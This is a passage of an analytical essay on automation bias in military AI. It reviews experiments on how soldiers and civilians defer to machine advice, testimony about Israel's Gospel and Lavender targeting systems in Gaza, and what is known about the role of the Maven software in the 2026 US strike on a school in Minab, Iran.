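In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and parts of each aircraft were hidden.

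An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether the advice was right. They also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after getting advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of it should have contradicted them. If people changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

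Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, from quiz questions, exposure to the subject and experience with the technology. After AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to question it.

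The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it appears, because it includes every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The rise from 20 to 25 per cent is a problem only if the extra changes were mostly mistakes. The peak is also near the average score, so "a little knowledge" describes the typical respondent. But if the curve is real, a short introductory course on AI could make officers rely on AI more without making them better at judging it.

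### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all the easier trials with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The study also used a regression, a statistical model, to adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. The regression included only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, so its rates are about twice as high.

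| Switched to a wrong AI answer | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Same errors, assuming half the advice was wrong | 7.8% (20 of 258) | 18.0% (143 of 796) |
| Regression, wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression figures better show what people do when a machine is wrong. They are not very precise, because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

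The 8.3 per cent figure understates how often a wrong AI would get past a cadet, because it leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no right answer to abandon. Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in the main rounds, they would have started out wrong 23 per cent of the time and switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one another 8 per cent of the time. About 31 per cent of the AI's mistakes would then get past them.

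### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and in making decisions may explain the gap, though they concede that they cannot prove it. Their own regression gives little support to the simplest version of this idea, since people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. (The model tested for a straight-line relationship, however, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.)

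The cadets were also much better at the task. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to defer to a supposedly extensively tested adviser. The gap in deference remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The two groups also differ in nationality and survey date. The civilians came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality. They took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had seen a chatbot invent facts. People's willingness to believe an "AI algorithm" could easily have changed in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap hardly matters because identifying aircraft takes no technical knowledge, which is true of the task but does not rule out a change in attitudes.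 In 2025 slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians had clearly leaned towards agreeing. West Point may have taught the cadets this caution, or they may have picked it up from three years of using AI and reading about it.

The result may also not apply to serving officers. The cadets were students in an introductory course, about 45 per cent of those invited took part, and their reward was a tiny course bonus. Their mistakes about aircraft harmed nobody. An officer with 15 years' service might be more sceptical of the equipment than a cadet, or might have learned to trust it more. The experiment measured commission errors but not omission errors, because participants could not revise their answers when no advice arrived.

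The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so their caution does not seem specific to machines. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while that description hardly affected the civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it did not help here because the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

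### Did they reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

These figures probably overstate aversion by a wide margin. The researchers counted a rejection when the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer, and they seem to have included people who had already given that answer. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 1,560 trials with advice. The reported total is 1,592, so the researchers cannot have dropped the many trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start.

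On this measure, a cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would "reject" correct advice in 50 per cent of trials, because the AI is right half the time. The cadet would be scored this way despite having no reason to change a correct answer. The similar scores for cadets and civilians are therefore poor evidence that the two groups distrusted AI equally. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

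### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

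Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the fear of it so often that it could become conventional wisdom without proof. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The study has by far the largest military sample of these experiments, and its screen was modelled on a real system. But people who prefer a human source may still miss a machine's errors. Suppose personnel approve 80 of 100 strikes when an analyst proposes them and 70 when software does. They are warier of the software, yet if 40 of the 100 targets are wrong, they are still approving at least 10 wrong ones.

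The effect of the extra detail is also hard to judge. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations". They also made people readier to approve the strikes the machine recommended, which is an improvement only if the targets were sound. A commenter who summarised the paper under Schneier's post noted that vengeful feelings towards the enemy went with higher approval rates. If so, soldiers' decisions may depend on their attitudes to the people being bombed as well as their attitudes to AI.

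### What senior officers say about trust

Senior US officers also describe their trust in AI as conditional. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services will draw future generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Each officer read several scenarios about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine details, including the technology's purpose, its precision and who regulated it.

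On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted it more when people kept some control over it and when it was regulated internationally. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, and cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed similar factors.

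In *Trust but verify*, an early commentary on the research, Lushenko (2024) stressed that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. But the average scores are above the middle of the scale, so "moderate trust" would be an equally fair summary.

The survey also made the judgement easier than it would be in a headquarters. The scenarios specified how precise the system was, how many civilians died and how much the system helped the mission. An officer looking at a recommended target does not know how the strike will turn out and may not know the system's error rate. People's actions can also differ from what they say about trust, as the pilots' responses to the false engine-fire warning showed.

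### Shooting with and without labels

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues measured behaviour directly by having trainee officers play a gunner protecting a patrol. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried text labels like those from image-recognition software, and half of the labels were wrong.

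The labels made no significant difference. In clear footage, 54 trainees decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, expecting this group to need the labels more. The group did worse overall but scored slightly higher with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent).

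The second result is almost certainly noise. The 27 trainees made only 108 decisions with each kind of label, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points.

The trainees had plenty of room to improve on one set of clips, which featured an oddly shaped camera. In clear footage, the researchers' model estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing produced a rifle, but a 32 per cent chance when the same person produced the camera. The trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels did not measurably reduce this error.

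Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Half the labels were wrong, so ignoring them was the right choice, and the experiment cannot show how the same people would treat software that was nearly always right. Some participants also found the clips slow and felt no urgency, which gave them more time to make their own visual judgments.

### A robot that answered at random

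Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found the highest reliance, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to say from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

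The robot disagreed with people at random in half the trials. When it did, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and their decision whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot spoke to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed.

People were selective about when they gave way. Taken together, the figures imply that they gave up about 72 per cent of their wrong answers and 53 per cent of their right ones. They were more likely to keep their answer if they had felt confident at the start or had first identified the people in the image as civilians. Those who thought the robot was intelligent gave way more often. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of one. In a second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one.

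Whether this was foolish depends on what the participants could have known. They would have done better to ignore the robot, but nobody told them how accurate it was or whether their earlier answers had been right. An officer using new software in an unfamiliar theatre could be in a similar position. But Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate real targeting, and real analysts can usually look at an image for longer than two-thirds of a second.

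The talking robot is also the closest these experiments come to a language model adviser, but it spoke from a set of prepared phrases such as "I don't agree". A language model can give reasons and answer objections, which might expose a bad recommendation or make it more persuasive.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. Still, people relied on the machine most when they had the least evidence of their own.

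| Study | What people could check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The person and the object, on video | Wrong labels had no significant effect |
| Kahn and colleagues | Enough of the aircraft to identify it | Cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8% of wrong-advice trials |
| *Black Box Warfare* | The information supplied with the proposed strike | Personnel preferred human sources, until they got more detail |
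| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a brief image | People reversed 58% of identifications when the robot disagreed |

Time pressure is a less convincing explanation. Holbrook's participants could think as long as they liked once the image reappeared, and they still deferred to the AI most often. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers a few percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both less time and more hidden features, so the result does not show which mattered.

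The sample probably matters as well. Only Kahn and colleagues compared military and civilian participants on the same task. They found a gap of about ten percentage points, part of which may reflect skill, nationality or the year of the survey. Even if military training caused the whole gap, its effect would be much smaller than the difference between the cadets' 8 per cent and the 58 per cent in Holbrook's experiment. Giving Holbrook's task to soldiers would show how much their training protects them when they cannot check.

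But being able to check the machine's advice is not enough by itself. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges and still followed most of the computer's wrong instructions. They were busy with other tasks, and their computer was usually right, whereas the advice in the cadet, Australian and robot experiments was no better than chance. The cadets and Holbrook's participants also had to commit to an answer before they heard the machine's, but an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box before making a judgment.

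## How closely did people check AI-generated targets in Gaza?

One Israeli intelligence officer says that, early in the Gaza war, he spent about 20 seconds checking each man that software had marked for bombing. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say that a trained analyst examines every target independently. No public record shows which account describes normal practice. The officers who have spoken mostly say that their superiors chose to cut checks, which is a different problem from automation bias.

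### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites, while Lavender deals with people. The IDF first used Gospel in combat in 2021 and describes it as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should research (IDF, 2024). The Washington Post's December 2024 report, carried by the NZ Herald, describes image recognition that can find tiny changes across years of satellite pictures, which may be signs of a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader who worked on the systems said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

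Most other public information comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, 2023) covered Gospel and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The intelligence sources in both were anonymous.

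The six officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Developers trained the software on data about known members, and it then looked for people with similar traits. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of traits that would be useful to such a machine, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. The book does not name Lavender.

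Some of these are poor clues in a war. Bombing forces many civilians to change address, and one source said Palestinians in wartime change phones "all the time". Another source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers. If so, the software learned to treat their patterns of communication as suspicious.

According to the officers, when a name scored above a threshold, an officer checked that the voice on the phone was a man's, since neither group has women in its military wing. Tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?" then reported when the man entered his family home, and staff compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit. The IDF describes a longer process, in which an analyst investigates the software's suggestion and the sources behind it, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander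 decides whether to strike.

### What the IDF denies

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF said it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That denial is difficult to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The colonel described a machine that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He does not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes, but the IDF's denial covered any system of this kind. The Post also reported that Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely someone is to be a militant.

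The colonel added that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions, which supports the IDF's main claim. The rest of the IDF's case is mostly rules, such as the one against using either tool as the sole basis for identifying a target. Rules show what the IDF required, but officers may ignore them or commanders may waive them. Even if Lavender was never an approved list of people to attack, as the IDF insists, officers may have used it as one.

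| Disputed point | Who asserts it | The IDF's position | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 20 seconds per check | "B.", a senior officer who did the checks | An analyst must examine each target independently | A former officer described similarly brief checks of Gospel's targets |
| 10% of names wrong | Officers who used Lavender, citing an internal sample | It gives no error rate | None public |
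| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two of the six officers | Staff assess each strike individually | Sources in the 2023 investigation described similar general limits |

### Twenty seconds

B. said he did dozens of checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". His account is good evidence of how long his own checks took, but he cannot speak for every officer.

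The former officer in the 2023 investigation said that a person would look at each of Gospel's targets but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source, from the IDF's targeting division, said staff worked from a checklist and their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. These accounts are useful support because they concern a different system, but they are not fully independent, since Abraham reported both investigations and some of his sources may have contributed to both.

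The Post's report confirms that an analyst vets Gospel's recommendations and that a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, but it does not establish that the vetting was thorough.

At its peak, according to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check them all in 206 hours. At an hour each, 200 people working 12-hour shifts would need about 15 days. The targeting division had hundreds of staff, according to Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF. They had other work, and an hour is probably much less than the "complex and lengthy" process that officers used before the war. Still, it seems the IDF could have checked far more carefully if it had been willing to bomb more slowly.

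### How many civilians a strike could kill

The two officers who gave figures of 15 and 20 were describing the first weeks of the war. B. said that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. Sources said that the IDF sometimes accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. For comparison, Abraham cites the US general Peter Gersten, who said that the limit for a low-level commander in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command.

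In the 2023 investigation, a source said that a directive called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised strikes on any target if they were expected to kill five or fewer civilians. That fits B.'s description of a general limit but conflicts with the IDF's statement that it never makes these assessments by category.

On-the-record statements by Israeli officials support the claim that commanders became more permissive, but not the particular numbers. The IDF's spokesman said on 9 October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff said that the air force had stopped firing small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". In a January 2025 reply to The New York Times, the IDF maintained that the same rules "yield different outcomes" in "different realities".

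A limit also protects people only if the estimate of who is in the building is right. According to Just Security, the IDF compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each area with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents had left. It then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate, and typically did not watch the house itself. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house for ten people counted as holding five. (The sources in the 2023 investigation were much more confident, and one said that the IDF knew "exactly" how many civilians would die in each home.)

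Families tend to leave together, so many of these houses would hold either ten people or nobody. If a Where's Daddy? alert shows that the father has just come home, his family has probably stayed, and the house likely holds close to ten people. The estimate would then be too low for the houses the IDF was about to bomb, and a strike expected to kill ten people would be allowed under a limit of five.

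### What a 10 per cent error rate means

The officers said that intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000.

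The true number at the peak could be higher, because the sample reflects only the threshold in use when staff drew it. B. said the total changed with the threshold and with how broadly the IDF defined a Hamas operative. According to the 2023 investigation, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. A list of 37,000 people that included all of them would still contain 7,000 others, or 19 per cent of the list. Some of the 7,000 may have belonged to Islamic Jihad.

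The error rate does not show how many strikes hit the wrong person, because the IDF did not bomb all 37,000 and nobody has published the number it did bomb. If it struck 3,000 of them and the errors were spread evenly, about 300 strikes would have been aimed at men who did not belong to the group.

Civilians may have made up a larger share of the strikes than of the target list, because the IDF waited for people to come home. Suppose a list has 90 militants and 10 civilians. On a given night, 30 per cent of the militants are at home, with the rest in tunnels or out fighting, while 90 per cent of the civilians are at home. The tracking software would find 27 militants and 9 civilians, so a quarter of the strikes would be aimed at civilians, who make up only a tenth of the list. A proper check before each strike would lower that share, but a check of the target's sex would catch a mistake only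 if the target was a woman.

B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking a sample of the people Lavender named to see whether they belonged to Hamas would not necessarily show who was carrying their phones a month later.

But even perfect identification would have prevented only a small share of the civilian deaths that the officers describe. If the IDF had struck 100 houses, each holding one targeted man and ten civilians, and had misidentified 10 per cent of the targets, 1,010 civilians would have died, including the ten misidentified men. If it had cancelled the ten mistaken strikes, 900 civilians would still have died, because its rules allowed it to kill ten civilians for each junior militant.

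### Bias or policy?

Most of what the officers describe is an instruction to rely on the machine, rather than automation bias, which is a fault in a person's judgement of it. They said that about two weeks into the war, the IDF let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence, and that they were to treat its output essentially as an order. On days with too few targets, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold predictably added police and civil defence workers to the list.

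Another officer defended the practice, arguing that a junior militant did not justify the time, so "you're willing to take the margin of error". He knew that the software made mistakes and considered them acceptable, so teaching him to be more sceptical of computers would probably not have changed anything. An order to verify every name might have made a big difference.

Some of the testimony resembles automation bias. B. said that officers dropped their early checks after finding that the system was usually right, much as people in experiments check a reliable machine less carefully. Commanders may also have trusted Lavender too much when they accepted tens of thousands of names on the basis of one sample. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about grieving soldiers, but that does not show that the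 mechanism was accurate enough to justify bombing a house.

An officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. Neither explanation fits this decision well, since he did not blame the software and nobody had ordered him to do it. The IDF had apparently left a decision about 1,200 homes to a fairly junior officer.

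An officer who approved hundreds of strikes has reason to say that he was following policy, and the IDF has reason to point to written rules that individuals may have broken. Dated orders and approval logs would help to settle who was responsible. If nearly everyone in a targeting cell took 20 seconds to check a target, they were probably following a policy, but if times varied widely under the same orders, individual habits mattered more.

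### Did the reports exaggerate the machine's part?

An analyst argued in an early commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank, that Gospel's role was probably narrower than reported, because commanders distrust military AI and would want several people to cross-check a target. The same analyst later wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the Lavender reports had challenged many of those assumptions. The analyst added that the facts remained contentious and that nobody could fully test the claims unless the IDF opened its systems.

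Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) discusses the Israeli scholars Mimran and Dahan, who see the tools as only a very preliminary step in targeting. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* makes a different objection, that "humans made all the decisions that matter". This is largely right. By the officers' own account, people set the threshold, raised the limit on civilian deaths and chose to bomb men at home. That is a reason to blame the software less, but it does not make the checks on targets any better.

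The timing also suggests that Lavender's role was smaller than the headlines implied. In the first five days of the war, the IDF struck 2,687 targets, or 537 a day. It classed half of them as "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Over the next 30 days, it struck an average of about 410 targets a day. The pace was highest before the IDF gave general approval to use Lavender's lists. The officers disagree about when the mass bombing of junior militants happened. One said it lasted only a week or two and then stopped to save bombs, while another said the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of people a few weeks into the war.

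Software may have mattered more in keeping the bombing going. Intelligence sources said the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014, when it was striking 100 to 200 a day. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that Israel's leaders had the intent but could not have killed on this scale without AI. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, in which Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why the air force had not struck 5,000 targets. When the chief of staff answered that his officers had not approved that many, Netanyahu said targets did not matter to him and told him to bring down buildings.

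If the account is accurate, the supply of approved targets was a constraint, and faster software would have eased it. But a prime minister who did not care about targets might have caused much of the same destruction without the software.

### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, after the Guardian reported on Israel's mass surveillance of Palestinian phone calls, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to cloud services. Microsoft's decision supports the officers' account of how much data the IDF collected, but provides little evidence about how anyone checked a target.

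The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, named after the IDF's acronym for collateral damage. The Guardian produced the film, which was first shown in Venice in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that it draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. Having 24 witnesses makes it less likely that the story rests on one officer's exaggeration. However, they spoke to the same journalist, and viewers cannot tell how many of them were also sources for his articles.

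*The language of extermination* (Kampmark, 2026) reports that the IDF called the film's portrayal of its targeting "distorted, misleading and disingenuous". The IDF updated its public explanation of Gospel and Lavender in October, but the explanation still describes rules and gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a target or how often they reject one. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents the argument that the IDF uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. Better estimates could reduce that damage, but only if commanders refuse to strike when the estimate is high.

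Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) and conclude that its use violates international humanitarian law. Their conclusion about what happened in Gaza can be no more reliable than the testimony about how officers used the system.

Israeli military officials reportedly accepted in January 2026 that about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, after long disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's figures. This narrows the dispute over the total, but the figure does not show how many of the dead were on Lavender's list, how many lived with someone who was, or how long anyone spent reviewing each target's file.

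## What part did AI play in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The strike began with US databases that still listed the school as part of a naval base, a mistake that had nothing to do with AI. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation have said that the Maven software then recommended the site for attack, and that some users wrongly expected it to warn them about out-of-date records. If so, misplaced trust in AI helped the mistake go unnoticed, though the evidence does not show that the school would have been safe without the software.

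### The strike and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Tomahawk cruise missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 in the morning, during the school week. A UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. One missile hit the school's lower floor, and shortly afterwards another hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (YAC News, 2026).

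Nobody has produced a final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN mission's figure is lower. YAC News reports it as at least 156, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) as 157, including 123 children. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, attributes a toll of more than 150, including about 120 schoolchildren, to Iranian officials, so the UN and Iranian counts may not be independent.

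### How the explanation changed

President Trump first blamed Iran, telling reporters in March that Iranian munitions were "very inaccurate". He later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, but Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that Iran is not known to have any.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to the version in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The White House replied that the investigation was ongoing. By June Trump was saying "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose.

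The inquiry then slowed down. CNN reported in July that a general from outside Central Command had taken it over and submitted findings in April (summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The DIA almost always conducts its own review of all the intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered one. One of CNN's sources said this review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Another official said Central Command had blocked anyone from looking into the matter. In June senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report, according to Newsday's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

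Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The officials said that some personnel had known within hours that the United States had hit the school. The officials blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on Maven (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). They also said that the full report had been nearly complete for months. A month later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

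Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Some may have an interest in blaming a contractor, another agency or their superiors.

### The record that nobody corrected

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

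The military's target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, but the people who planned the strike never saw the note. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its MIDB entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, which may be the same finding. Maven's main selling point is that it brings scattered data together, but it evidently did not bring this note to the planners.

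The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If that is right, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the school already had its painted walls and pitch. The planners may have needed a reason to doubt the label on the picture more than they needed a newer picture, since somebody who has been told that a building belongs to a naval base may see a football pitch as part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point, that reviewers with outdated information had little reason for doubt unless they compared old images with new ones.

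### The people who could have checked

A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate targets years in advance, and that people might not look at an entry again until commanders consider a strike. This makes the final check very important. US doctrine provides for "target vetting", which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but vetting is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

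More seriously, CNN's sources alleged that senior commanders had, for "expediency", ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran. Analysts were still updating the files when the strikes began.

The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the error, but none of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Soon after he took office in 2025, Hegseth sharply cut back the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). Torpey, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's teams working to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

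Ten people working 12-hour shifts would have needed a little over eight days to spend an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets, and one person would have needed 83 days. An hour would probably have been enough to identify a school that appeared on Google Maps. However, more staff would have helped only if planners had shown them the list, and Bloomberg linked the staff's absence to decisions about the team's role as well as to the cuts.

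### Did Maven recommend the school?

According to Bloomberg's sources, the site was already labelled as an IRGC facility when it went into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. On this account, people, not Maven, had found the building and classified it as military years earlier.

"Recommended" could mean that the software ranked the site highly, matched it to a missile, or only kept it on the list while sorting thousands of entries. The summaries of Bloomberg's report do not specify which.

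Other accounts give the software a smaller part. In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, thinks the building was probably already in a contingency plan for war with Iran and that Maven at most pulled it from a database of approved targets. These accounts are consistent with Bloomberg's if people created the faulty entry and Maven passed it on with a recommendation. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not establish that Claude had anything to do with this target.

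Only one news organisation, citing anonymous sources, has reported that Maven recommended the site, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Maven's logs should record when the site entered the system, how it ranked and who approved it. Even if Maven clearly recommended the site, that may have made little difference, because the IRGC's navy was already a top target.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it leaves open what the person relied on.

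### The warning that never came

Automation bias requires misplaced trust in a machine, so a mistake caused by stale data alone does not qualify. An officer working from a 2012 paper file could have made the same mistake. US planners made a similar one in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because their databases lacked its new address.

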